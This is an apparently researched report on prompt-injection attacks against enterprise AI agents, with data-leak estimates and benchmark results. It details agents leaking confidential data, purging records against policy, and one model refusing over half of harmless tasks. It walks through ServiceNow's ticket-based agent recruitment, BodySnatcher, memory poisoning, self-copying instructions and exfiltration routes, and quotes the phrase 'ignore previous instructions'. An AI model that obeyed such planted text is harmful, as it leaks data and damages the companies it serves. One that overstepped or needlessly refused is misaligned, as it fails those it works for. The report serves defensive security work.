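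| PipeLeak, Agentforce (disclosed April 2026) | Anyone who could fill in a public lead form | Yes, by asking the agent about the lead | Lead records in the CRM | Email from the agent | Fixed the reported scenario and required confirmation for email actions by default |

It is less certain that ShareLeak works without user participation than that AgentFlayer does. Microsoft specified no user participation for ShareLeak, but it specified the same for EchoLeak, which didn't work until the victim asked Copilot a question.

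In three of the four cases the agent emailed the data. This is difficult to prevent because companies give these agents email so that they can write to people outside the company. Dana's firm could restrict its agent to answering the address an enquiry came from. This would stop a planted instruction from making the agent send records to a third party, but it would not have worked in Zenity's test, where the attacker wrote the enquiry himself and the agent replied to him.

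Employee confirmation can protect an agent like Zenity's only if the company gives up running it unattended. McKinsey's agent was useful because it sorted requests without supervision.

The theft also depended on how many records the agent could read while handling one enquiry. In Noma's test, the employee wanted to answer one person who had filled in a form, but the agent could look up the email addresses of all the others. None of the fixes the vendors have described reduces that access. A company could itself limit the agent to the record of the customer whose request it is handling. However, a new lead's record contains little besides what the stranger typed, and a useful answer may require the price list, the delivery schedule or help from another agent that can read them.

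## How can a weak agent make a more privileged one act?

A company can limit an agent to the one record it is working on, but this does little to protect other records if the agent can hand tasks to another agent that can read everything. Business platforms offer such handovers because a single request often needs several skills, but the handovers also make second-order prompt injection possible.

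### How agents find one another

Most platforms use a coordinating component, usually called an orchestrator, which splits a request into tasks and passes each one to the agent whose short description of its abilities seems to fit. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which only the orchestrator knows about all the agents. Two of the descriptions amount to "sends emails" and "runs database queries". A language model chooses the agent, so text in its input can influence the choice.

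ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist AI agents* describes an Orchestrator that routes tasks between agents and gets help for any that run into difficulty. AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, found that one agent can recruit another if three conditions are met, and that ServiceNow's defaults met all of them. The language model must support discovery, which both available models did. The agents must be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents into one team if a company made them available in the same chat channel. Each agent must also be marked as discoverable, which happened when someone published it.

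An administrator who publishes two unrelated agents to the same chat window may therefore connect them without knowing it. She can still control access with two ServiceNow settings quoted in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products. One controls who may discover or invoke an agent, and the other controls what data it can use. Neither setting depends on who wrote the text that the agent reads.

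### The ticket that recruited a second agent

In November 2025 AppOmni published an attack that used these defaults. Aaron Costello, its head of research, set up two ready-made ServiceNow agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorized incident tickets. The other could read, create and update records, including tickets. He also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

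As that user, Costello submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent reading it to copy the contents of a second, confidential ticket into this one, using other agents if needed. The administrator then used the sorting agent on the ticket. That agent had no tool for copying the contents, so the platform found the record agent, which copied them. The ordinary user then opened his ticket and read the confidential text.

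Suppose the same thing happens at Dana's furniture firm. Tom works in the warehouse, and Priya administers the ticket system. Tom has heard rumours of job cuts and correctly guesses that the personnel department has sent IT a ticket listing the accounts to close.

| Step | Whose rights apply | What the permission check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Tom tries to open the personnel ticket | Tom's | He may not read it, so the system refuses |
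| Tom submits a ticket containing planted text | Tom's | Any employee may submit a ticket |
| Priya asks the sorting agent to categorise Tom's ticket | Priya's | She may read every ticket |
| The record agent reads the personnel ticket | Priya's | She may read every ticket |
| The record agent copies the list into Tom's ticket | Priya's | She may edit every ticket |
| Tom opens his own ticket | Tom's | He may read what he submitted |

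The system refuses Tom only when he tries openly. In every later step, someone with the necessary rights appears to be using them. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's agents work with the rights of the person who started the conversation, unless a customer configures them otherwise, and the rights of the person who wrote the planted text don't matter. If Tom could use the agents himself, they would have his rights and could not open the personnel ticket. They could not open it for a warehouse colleague who asked about Tom's ticket either, so he needs someone with rights like Priya's to ask.

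The "weak" and "powerful" agents in this test had the same permissions but different tools, and only the record agent could write to a ticket. A company that reviewed only the sorting agent's tools would have concluded that it could do little harm. That would have been wrong, because discovery let the sorting agent enlist the record agent.

Tom also got the confidential text in an unusual way, since it never left the company's software. He didn't need an image, link or email, only a place that Priya could write to and he could read. A list of approved web addresses like Salesforce's would not have affected this attack. Willison's third condition for data theft, the ability to communicate externally, therefore has to include writing to any record the attacker can open.

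Costello's attacker had an account, but at a company that turns customers' emails into tickets, an outsider might be able to plant the same text by email. He couldn't open the ticket, so he would have to get the data sent to him. AppOmni reports that its agents emailed records out in an installation with outgoing mail enabled. In another test, an agent made the ordinary user an administrator.

### Defaults, settings and the filter

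Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", not a bug. ServiceNow also told AppOmni that the agents were working as intended. But the defaults that AppOmni lists explain only how the agents found each other. AppOmni writes that the attack also requires tools that run without a person's approval, and it doesn't claim that the record agent's tools did so by default. A ServiceNow customer who kept the defaults was therefore exposed to one agent recruiting another unwantedly, but not necessarily to the whole attack.

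AppOmni also had a commercial interest. On 19 November, as news of the attack spread, it launched a product to block prompt injection in ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025), though customers can check the settings AppOmni describes without buying the product.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests. AppOmni doesn't explain how this filter works or why it failed, but the planted text, like EchoLeak's email, resembled an ordinary office request. It was harmful only because Tom wasn't allowed to see the result, which the wording didn't show. By the time the record agent received its task, the request also came from ServiceNow's own software, in a conversation an administrator had started.

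### BodySnatcher needed no deception

In January 2026 AppOmni disclosed another ServiceNow flaw, BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). An attacker with no account could exploit it knowing only a user's email address, and didn't have to plant any text for an agent to find.

The fault began in the interface that lets other programs, such as a chat program, pass messages to ServiceNow's Virtual Agent, an older chatbot. A program proves its identity to this interface with a secret. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it shipped them with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact any customer's system. The interface then matched the sender to a ServiceNow account by email address alone, without requiring a password or second proof of identity, so an attacker who gave Priya's address was treated as Priya.

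Without AI agents, this would have achieved fairly little. AppOmni's attacker could send a message to the support staff in an administrator's name but couldn't see their replies. However, the interface could also start an internal process that runs any active AI agent, even one the company had never made available in any chat. One of the agents ServiceNow supplied to every customer could create records in any table, including the tables of users and their roles. AppOmni used it to create an account with administrator rights, then set its password through the ordinary "forgot password" page.

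User approval offers no protection when the attacker is posing as the user. The agent asked for approval before it created each record. The attacker couldn't see the question, but he knew it was coming, so he sent a second message telling the agent to go ahead.

BodySnatcher and the ticket attack had similar results but need different fixes. In BodySnatcher, the agent carried out a request that appeared to come from a genuine administrator, so a model that never followed planted text would have done the same. Requiring a second proof of identity would have stopped BodySnatcher at the start, but not the ticket attack, because Priya had signed in properly.

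GCVE, a database of security flaws, classes BodySnatcher as "execution with unnecessary privileges". That describes the agent's excessive privileges better than the broken sign-in, though both contributed. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven flaw found to date. Its consequences for a customer could be extremely severe, but AI made an old kind of mistake more damaging rather than causing it.

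AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow repaired it a week later by replacing the secret and removing the agent, and customers who run the software on their own servers had to install an update. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reported that no attackers were known to have used the flaw. The removed agent has the same name as the record agent in the ticket attack, so the repair probably also removed that attack's most useful tool, though customers can still build a similar agent.

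### Do agents obey each other too readily?

AppOmni showed that one agent could recruit another, but not how often this works. Researchers have measured the success rate on test systems, and their results vary widely.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install malicious software. Seventeen did so at least once when a user asked directly, and 15 when the instruction was hidden in a document. When an agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, all 18 did it, including the three that had refused the document's instruction, one of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

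The 100% is a share of models, not of attempts. Each model received six versions of the instruction up to three times each, and a single success made it "vulnerable". The agents had only minimal instructions about security, and the second agent's only job was to do what it was told. The result shows that a model that refuses in one setting may comply in another, but it doesn't show how likely an attack on a real company would be.

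Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, report success rates per attempt, which suggest the opposite. They built a chain of six agents to analyse financial documents and tried 50 texts for each of 14 kinds of attack. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 43% for attacks through documents and other outside data. Attempts to make an agent delegate work outside the intended chain, the closest match to the ServiceNow attack, succeeded 26% of the time. These rates are the highest among three models, all from 2024, so they overstate the average even for that generation. However, the study used a fixed set of texts, while an attacker could keep adjusting theirs.

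The form of a message may matter more than whether an agent sends it. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) hid a false error message in files and web pages. According to the message, the only way to read a file was to run it. The agent that opened the file reported this error, and the orchestrator then sent the file to an agent that could run programs. The web page attack worked 45% to 64% of the time on average in three open-source frameworks, while conventional planted instructions worked at most 1% of the time.

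Triedman and colleagues describe the reading agent as a confused deputy because it passed the attacker's demand to the orchestrator as a report from a trusted agent. In some runs, one agent refused to write harmful code, but the system found another way to run it. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old. Some of the paper's averages also look too low. For one set-up it reports an average of 58%, but the rates it lists for the four models average 77%.

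Attacks were much less successful in a small study, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026). Attempts to spread a secret through a group chat of agents mostly failed, and in one case an agent revealed the secret but the other two didn't repeat it. When an orchestrator managed the agents, a request sent once failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three of five. With so few trials, the study mainly suggests that a single refusal is poor evidence that a system is safe.

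### A laboratory version of the ServiceNow attack

The experiment by Naik and colleagues comes closest to the case of Tom and Priya. An orchestrator managed a database agent and an email agent. The database had a public table, where the attacker could plant text, and a private table with employees' social security numbers, which only privileged users could read. The attacker, who lacked that access, had to wait for a privileged user to ask an innocent question, such as which department a colleague worked in.

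The researchers ran each of five models 3,000 times and counted a success only if the numbers reached the attacker's address. When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the data about once in every 7 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 34 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked it once in all its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

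Claude Sonnet 4 did worse in a variation with no email agent, in which the attacker had the private data copied into the public table. The attack succeeded once in every 78 to 500 attempts, depending on the size of the database. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to treat unfamiliar email addresses as suspicious, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the ServiceNow method of copying data into the attacker's own ticket would be harder for such a model to detect than an email to a stranger.

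Using the most resistant model as the orchestrator also doesn't reliably prevent data theft. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, the data leaked once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, and the orchestrator did not treat the paraphrase as suspicious.

Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of one in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. They seem to assume that everyone asks one question a day, that every question brings up the planted text, and that everyone is allowed to read the private data. At Dana's firm, only Priya's questions would count, so the wait would be much longer, though the attacker would lose nothing by waiting.

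### Safe agents in an unsafe system

A newer study shows that agents can be safe individually but unsafe together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL, a design that splits an agent's work between two models. One model plans the steps from the user's request and never sees outside text. The other reads outside text but can't choose actions. Planted text can therefore change what an agent writes but can't add a step to the plan.

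The researchers gave this protection to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator and the database agent both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary, with the planted instruction still in it, in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted command for the next.

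They also prove that the problem is general, provided that users can ask an agent to use any two of its tools in turn and feed the result of the first into the second. If an agent that can read untrusted text has another agent below it, some request will make it read the text and include it in an instruction to that agent. If it has an agent above it, that agent can receive the text and send it back down in a new instruction. Either way, an agent plans from the attacker's words. The proof shows that a route exists in every such system, but it doesn't show that an attacker can easily use it.

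The attacks rarely succeeded against newer models. The researchers adapted an existing test to systems of several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's result doesn't show general resistance, since stronger attacks that adapt to the model might work. Claude Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless tasks in the test, so its low rate may partly reflect doing less work. With CaMeL on each agent, the average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every remaining successful attack crossed from one agent to another in the way the researchers had described.

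### Instructions that copy themselves

In all these cases the attack ends once the second agent has acted, but planted text can also instruct each agent to pass it on. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested this in 2,250 trials on five models, using text designed to be copied into the file of standing instructions an agent loads when it starts. About 23% of attempts failed at that step. Once the text was in the file, no agent removed it. The text travelled furthest, across four or more agents on average, when agents passed on a fixed file or web address. When each agent rewrote the text, a coordinator's order could weaken into a colleague's suggestion.

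*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked how an infection spread between agents through shared documents and the agents' memories. Agents infected early passed it to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, enough for an outbreak to grow, but more than half of the infected agents passed it to none. The agents that spread it most were those whose work was read by the most other agents. A ticket system gives an agent many readers, although the experiments didn't test ServiceNow's.

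The spread also depended heavily on the choice of model. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), the most successful texts kept spreading from agent to agent at an almost constant rate, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped them completely. It deleted the planted text from its own instructions and warned the next agent.

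## How much data can one hijacked agent reach?

An agent's reach is all the data it could read with the permissions it holds. In one run, meaning its work on one request, the agent retrieves only part of that data, and the exit route, such as a link or an email, may have room for only part of what it retrieved. If an attacker hijacks Dana's assistant, a news report may say that he could have stolen all 200,000 files she can open, even though a single answer might give him only a few hundred words.

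### A limit on the loss

Suppose a hijacked agent can reach *A* words of data, retrieves at most *r* words in a run and can send out at most *c* words per run through the exit route. One run can leak no more than the smaller of *r* and *c*. After *n* runs, the attacker has at most *n* × min(*r*, *c*) words, and never more than *A*.

Both *r* and *c* apply to the whole run, and *r* includes the chat history and anything else in the model's input. An assistant that can open ten links while answering one question has ten times the capacity of a single link.

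Counting words can also understate what an attacker learns. If an agent queries a database of a million records for total sales by region, it retrieves only a few lines of text, but those lines summarise every record.

The formula gives a maximum, and an attack may take much less or fail. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) tested models from five providers and found that leakage depended on the exit route and the wording of the prompt as well as on the stored data. When the researchers removed explicit instructions to extract data, leakage fell sharply for all five providers' models.

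### A copilot with 200,000 files

In this illustration, Dana's copilot can read 200,000 files and retrieves 20 passages of 300 words for each question, or 6,000 words in total. Twenty passages is realistic, because the interface Microsoft gives other programs to Copilot's retrieval returns at most 25 results per query. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Running Copilot Retrieval Searches with the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK* (2026), these results are extracts of text from SharePoint, OneDrive and connectors. Copilot itself may run several queries for one question, so its total could be higher.

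At six characters a word, including the space, a 2,000-character link carries about 330 words, or about 250 if the attacker uses a common encoding that takes a third more room. An email can carry all 6,000 words the agent retrieves, so the limit there is how much the agent can retrieve. If the firm blocked email but not the link, it would cut the maximum loss per run by more than 90%.

If the files average 1,000 words each, Dana can reach 200 million words. Stealing them all would take about 600,000 runs by link or 33,000 by email, even if no passage came up twice. The attacker has to wait for Dana to use the assistant. If her questions bring up the planted text twice a day for 250 working days, he gets at most 165,000 words by link or 3 million by email. That is about 0.08% or 1.5% of the words she can reach.

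Microsoft's *Show more results in Copilot Chat* (2025) describes a feature that lets users request more emails, meetings and files by typing something like "show me more". If an attacker's planted text could trigger the same search, one conversation could retrieve several batches of results.

Splitting the stolen text across several web requests can also increase the total, but it makes the attack less reliable. In *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of 480 runs, splitting reduced the leak rate for a single request from 97% to 26%, and more complicated instructions failed more often. In 95% of the successful attacks, the data left only through network requests while the assistant's reply looked harmless. A user who sees a normal reply has no reason to stop asking questions, so the attacker may get many attempts.

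### A support agent with a million records

Suppose a support agent can read 1 million customer records, and its search tool returns at most 200 per query. The agent needs at least 5,000 queries to read them all. At one query per run, an attacker would need at least 5,000 runs, but many agents can make repeated queries in a single run.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) limits each agent to 300 tool calls per run and cuts off results at 32,000 characters. A result containing 200 records could therefore hold 160 characters for each, enough for a name, an email address and a phone number but not a history of complaints. An agent that used every call for a query could read 60,000 such records in one run and the whole database in 17 runs.

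Sending the records out would take longer, because the model has to write each one into an email. At about four characters per token, a record takes 40 tokens. Sadon and colleagues allowed 600,000 tokens of output per run, enough for 15,000 records, so the attacker would need 67 runs. Their limits were for a test, and real products have their own. If the company let the agent read only 20 records per run, the attacker would need 50,000 runs.

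The attacker may be able to start those runs himself. Zenity's Copilot Studio agent began work whenever an email arrived, so an attacker could have sent it 67 emails in an afternoon. An attacker who targets a copilot has to wait for an employee to ask it a question, so a large theft is much slower even if the copilot can reach as much data as the support agent.

### Why a few words can be enough

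A login code may have only six digits. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) lists authentication codes among the data that SearchLeak exposed. An attacker who steals a password can also get around the assistant's limits. If he can sign in as Dana, he can download her files directly, no matter how few passages Copilot retrieves.

Other short facts are valuable in themselves. Suppose the memo on Dana's timber contract sets a ceiling of £420 per cubic metre, and the sawmill had planned to ask for £380. If the sawmill learns the ceiling, it could raise its price to match, which would cost the firm an extra £160,000 on 4,000 cubic metres. The attacker needs only three digits, but the assistant has to retrieve the right memo and select the right figure from it.

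*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested agents on 16 tasks in a simulated bank, using planted text to request personal data that the agents had already seen during their work. The models were especially likely to refuse requests containing the word "password". But when the text also requested one or two other details, such as an address or an account balance, most of them revealed the password more often. The models are now old, but the finding suggests that an agent's refusal to reveal a password when asked for nothing else is weak evidence that the password is safe.

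### Memory can turn one attack into many leaks

A planted email can affect an answer only if retrieval finds it. An instruction in an assistant's memory can affect later conversations even after the original document is gone, as Rehberger demonstrated with Copilot. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied a version they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document or web page makes the assistant store a false memory about its user that stays inactive until a later conversation. The attack fails unless the assistant saves the memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. If it succeeds, the attacker can affect further conversations without sending anything new.

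*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack on a user's calendar. The user asks an agent an ordinary question about a text, image or PDF that contains a planted rule, and the agent may save that rule to memory. If it does, the rule makes the agent invite the attacker's account when the user later asks for a new calendar event.

Each invitation reveals the details of only one meeting, but the attacker learns about meetings planned after the attack too. To estimate the possible loss, a company therefore has to count both what the agent can read today and everything it will be able to read until someone removes the memory.

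The stored text doesn't have to look like an instruction. In an example from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a network guide describes re-entering credentials on an outside website as the standard way to stay connected to Wi-Fi. The agent stores this as company policy. If it later repeats the advice to an employee, she may type her password into the attacker's website. The password would never pass through the agent, so the formula for the agent's maximum loss doesn't cover this theft.

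### Changing and deleting records

The formula also doesn't cover damage to data. An instruction to delete a million records can be shorter than a link, and the attacker doesn't need a way to get data out because he doesn't want a copy. Tenable's test agent changed the price of a trip to $0 without sending any data out.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "blast radius" for the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a system requires a new authorisation. It describes a database incident in which a single credential gave an agent access to both the live data and the backups, which the operator had thought of as separate. An agent that wipes a customer database may set the firm back a day if it can't reach the backups, but if it can, the firm may lose all its records.

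A company has to assess an agent's read and write access separately. One agent may be able to read every customer's record but change only the status of a ticket. Another may be able to add leads to a database that it can't search. The first agent puts confidentiality at greater risk. The second might fill the database with false records but couldn't steal any.

Sadon and colleagues found that an agent broke a stated policy in only 13 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer. Almost all were attempts to purge records that the company had to keep. The overall rate makes this behaviour look rarer than it was, because only one of the 41 tasks involved the purge and each of the 19 models ran that task just three times. A simulated senior employee pressed for the deletion in that task, so the result also doesn't show how often planted text could cause one.

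### Reach by role and product

Reach depends mainly on whose permissions the agent uses. The table gives typical cases, but job titles alone don't determine what anyone can open.

| Whose permissions the agent uses | Typical reach | What a short leak could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's | Her mailbox, her team's files and anything open to all staff | A price ceiling or a login code |
| An executive's | Her mailbox, board papers, budgets and personnel decisions | The name of a company the firm plans to buy |
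| An administrator's | Potentially every record in the system, with the power to change many of them | A credential that opens other systems |
| A shared support agent's own | The records of every customer who might ask for help | Another customer's address or order |

An executive's copilot may reach fewer files than an administrator's, but the executive is more likely to have a secret that a competitor would pay for. Administrators can reduce their own exposure by using a copilot only from an ordinary account. Oversharing lets an employee's copilot reach more files, sometimes including ones that only an executive should see.

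A shared agent can have access to more data than any of its users. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that helps developers across a company and uses the company's own credentials. A developer who can't open a code repository can ask the agent to fetch its contents. An attacker who takes over that developer's account can do the same without exploiting any software flaw. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare raised a similar worry about colleagues who share agents that can open patient records.

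A hijacked Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini Enterprise assistant can generally reach whatever the employee using it is allowed to open in the connected stores. An Agentforce or Copilot Studio agent may reach much more or much less than the employee can, depending on the agent's credentials. A ServiceNow agent's reach normally depends on who starts the conversation.

How much data a hijacked agent can reach also depends on how many data stores it is connected to. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) lists systems that a company's departments may use, including GitHub for source code, Jira, Confluence, Salesforce, Slack, email and analytics databases. An agent connected to all of them could expose customer records, unreleased software and staff correspondence, although each run would retrieve only part of this.

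### Claims of total access

Headlines about these flaws usually describe what the agent can reach. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* is about SearchLeak, but Varonis's published example took the subject line of one email. ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data* lists emails, calendar events and files that the attack might have exposed, but explains that the data was sent out inside a web address. An attacker could hardly empty an inbox of several thousand messages that way with one click.

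Other disclosures also described more data than the tests reached. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* warned that ForcedLeak could expose sensitive CRM data, but Noma's test took only email addresses. The "entire CRM" in Zenity's heading consisted of dozens of test records.

A real theft could take more data than a published demonstration, because researchers can stop once they have shown that an exit route works, while a criminal would probably keep going. The likely loss therefore lies between the size of the published sample and the total amount of data the agent can reach. To estimate it, a company would need to know how much its agent retrieves, how much the exit route can carry and how often the attack can run, but the disclosures rarely give all three.

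BodySnatcher comes closest to supporting a claim of total access. ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) warned that attackers could take over the whole system, and AppOmni had used the flaw to create an administrator account. With such an account, an attacker could use ServiceNow's ordinary screens, where the agent's limits on retrieval and output no longer applied. The attack didn't use planted text, so it isn't evidence that an injected instruction can usually gain the same access.

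### Do agents protect confidential customer data?

An agent with wide reach would be less dangerous if it reliably refused to give confidential data to the wrong person. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), from Salesforce's research division, tested whether agents do this, using two simulated companies built in Salesforce's software. One served businesses and had 29,101 records, and the other served consumers and had 54,569. At 200 records per query, an agent could read the smaller database in 146 queries, so limiting the number of records per query may do little to protect a small company.

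The test contained 4,280 requests. Most involved 19 kinds of ordinary work, such as directing a support case to the right team or finding an error in a quote. Another 480 were for confidential information, such as another customer's contact details, internal sales figures or unpublished pricing rules, and the agent was supposed to refuse them.

The published refusal rates are for the company that serves businesses. None of the nine models refused more than 2.9% of the confidential requests under the standard instructions. When the researchers told them to decline such requests, the rates ranged from 1.7% for Llama 4 Maverick to 62.9% for GPT-4o-mini. The added instruction had less effect in longer conversations, where GPT-4o-mini's rate fell to 47.9%.

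Huang and colleagues conclude that protecting confidentiality often makes agents worse at useful work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on two kinds of customer-facing task fell from 38.8% to 33.1% with the added confidentiality instruction. But GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 8.5% in single exchanges, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose, so the effect varies between models.

A low refusal rate also doesn't mean the agents disclosed the data in nearly every other case. An agent that searched for a customer's phone number and failed to find it had not refused, and these models failed most of their ordinary customer-facing tasks. The test does show that most models made little attempt to protect confidential data when someone simply asked for it, without planting any text.

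*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four scenarios with protected fields in customer records. The agents failed in 5.6% of runs when they worked alone and in 24.9% when they dealt with a simulated user, who might claim a supervisor's approval or threaten legal action. The two settings differed in several ways, so pressure from the user may not explain the whole increase. Even the higher figure is far below what CRMArena-Pro's near-zero refusal rates might suggest, though the two tests measured different things.

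An agent can also reveal too much during a legitimate task. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on writing messages to colleagues or outsiders from a mixture of necessary and sensitive information. Depending on the model, between 15.8% and 50.9% of the messages disclosed something they shouldn't have. When GPT-5 received more items of both kinds, its messages leaked something more often but disclosed a smaller share of the sensitive items.

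In October 2026, Sadon and colleagues tested the most recent models on a commercial product that simulates a company's business systems. Agents sent sensitive data to the wrong audience in 249 of the 2,304 answered runs, and 18 of the 19 models did so at least once. In one task, a customer asked about its account, and twelve models revealed the company's confidential estimate of how likely the customer was to leave. Seven of them did so in all three attempts.

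On questions involving confidential fields or planted documents, Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 3 of 36 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33. These counts include runs in which the agent repeated false statements from planted text, so they don't measure data theft alone. The shared instructions for most tasks didn't specify who could receive which data, and a company could give clearer ones.

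*Trilemma* (2026) measured the effect of clearer instructions on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As the confidentiality instruction became stricter, the share of agents that disclosed one private preference fell from 71% to 29% and then to 1%. The same instructions worked less well for another fact, that someone was unprepared for a piece of work. The number of agents that disclosed it fell from 35 to 17, then rose to 23 under the strictest wording. A few of those 23 could use the fact to support their case for getting the work they were seeking.

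## Have criminals attacked these agents, or only researchers?

Researchers carried out all the attacks on commercial assistants described so far, and they reported their findings to the vendors. There is much less evidence about whether criminals have used planted text to steal from a real company, and some of it concerns hidden advertising or thefts in which the AI model played no part.

### Grading the evidence

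| Grade | What it shows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Planted text can make agents built for a test leak data | The database and email agents that Naik and colleagues tested |
| Proof on a live product | The attack works on software that companies use | EchoLeak, GeminiJack, ForcedLeak, ShareLeak, PipeLeak, SearchLeak and the ServiceNow ticket attack |
| Planted text found in the wild | People other than researchers are trying to influence AI systems | Promotional links in emails and hidden text on web pages |
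| Confirmed attempt on a company's agent | A hostile outsider's text reached a particular company's agent | Not recorded in the disclosures above or the surveys below |
| Confirmed theft | Planted text made a company's agent send real data to an attacker | Not recorded in the disclosures above or the surveys below |

Zenity's attack on a customer-service agent also counts as a demonstration on a live product because it used the real Copilot Studio, though with test data.

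A demonstration on a live product shows that an attack can work, but not that any criminal wants to use it. Planted text found in the wild is evidence that someone is trying, though the attempt may not work. A confirmed theft would show both intent and a working attack. These disclosures and surveys report none, but that doesn't prove that no theft has happened.

### Hidden advertising in "Summarize with AI" buttons

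Suppose Dana reads a blog post about timber prices and clicks a button labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opens her assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the blog's owner, a sawmill, as a trusted source on timber. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour that sawmill when Dana later asks for a list of suppliers.

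Microsoft (2026) calls this AI recommendation poisoning. In a study published in February, its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including a security vendor and companies in finance, health and legal services. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory". One is a package of ready-made code for adding such buttons to a website.

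Microsoft stresses that every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers, but it counted only prompts designed to promote something. It would have left out links designed to steal data, so the study can't show whether thieves were sending links in the same email traffic. The study also doesn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the instructions. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours previously reported in Copilot.

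The study shows that ordinary companies will plant instructions for AI assistants when the tools are free and the risk seems low. A thief could use the same kind of link, as Varonis did in SearchLeak, but would also need a way to get the data out. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, told IT Pro in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most examples came from security researchers.

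### What surveys of the public web found

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) contains the most detailed count of planted text. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". The researchers then checked the matches, since many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

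They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 sites, because some site owners had put the same text on many pages. Two search services that scan internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312 injections, for a total of 15,387.

More than half of these texts were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work. Another 3,100 were traps for bots, such as an instruction to include a particular word in any form an AI filled in. About 1,500 promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. Some texts had more than one purpose.

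Only 13 of the 15,387 texts sought data. Nine asked for the system's hidden instructions and four asked for other secrets. Khodayari and colleagues inferred from the wording that these 13 were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, but they had no evidence that such an agent had read any of them.

The texts also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, the researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing planted text. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed it most often, in at most 8% of trials. When the page kept its original structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. About half of the 15,387 texts were in HTTP headers, the technical information a web server sends with a page, so they would never reach an assistant that receives only the page's text.

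Google published a survey in April 2026 that also used Common Crawl, which collects two to three billion pages a month. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify each text by purpose, and then had people check the results. Google found pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, advertising, and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one site that sent them to a page that never finished loading.

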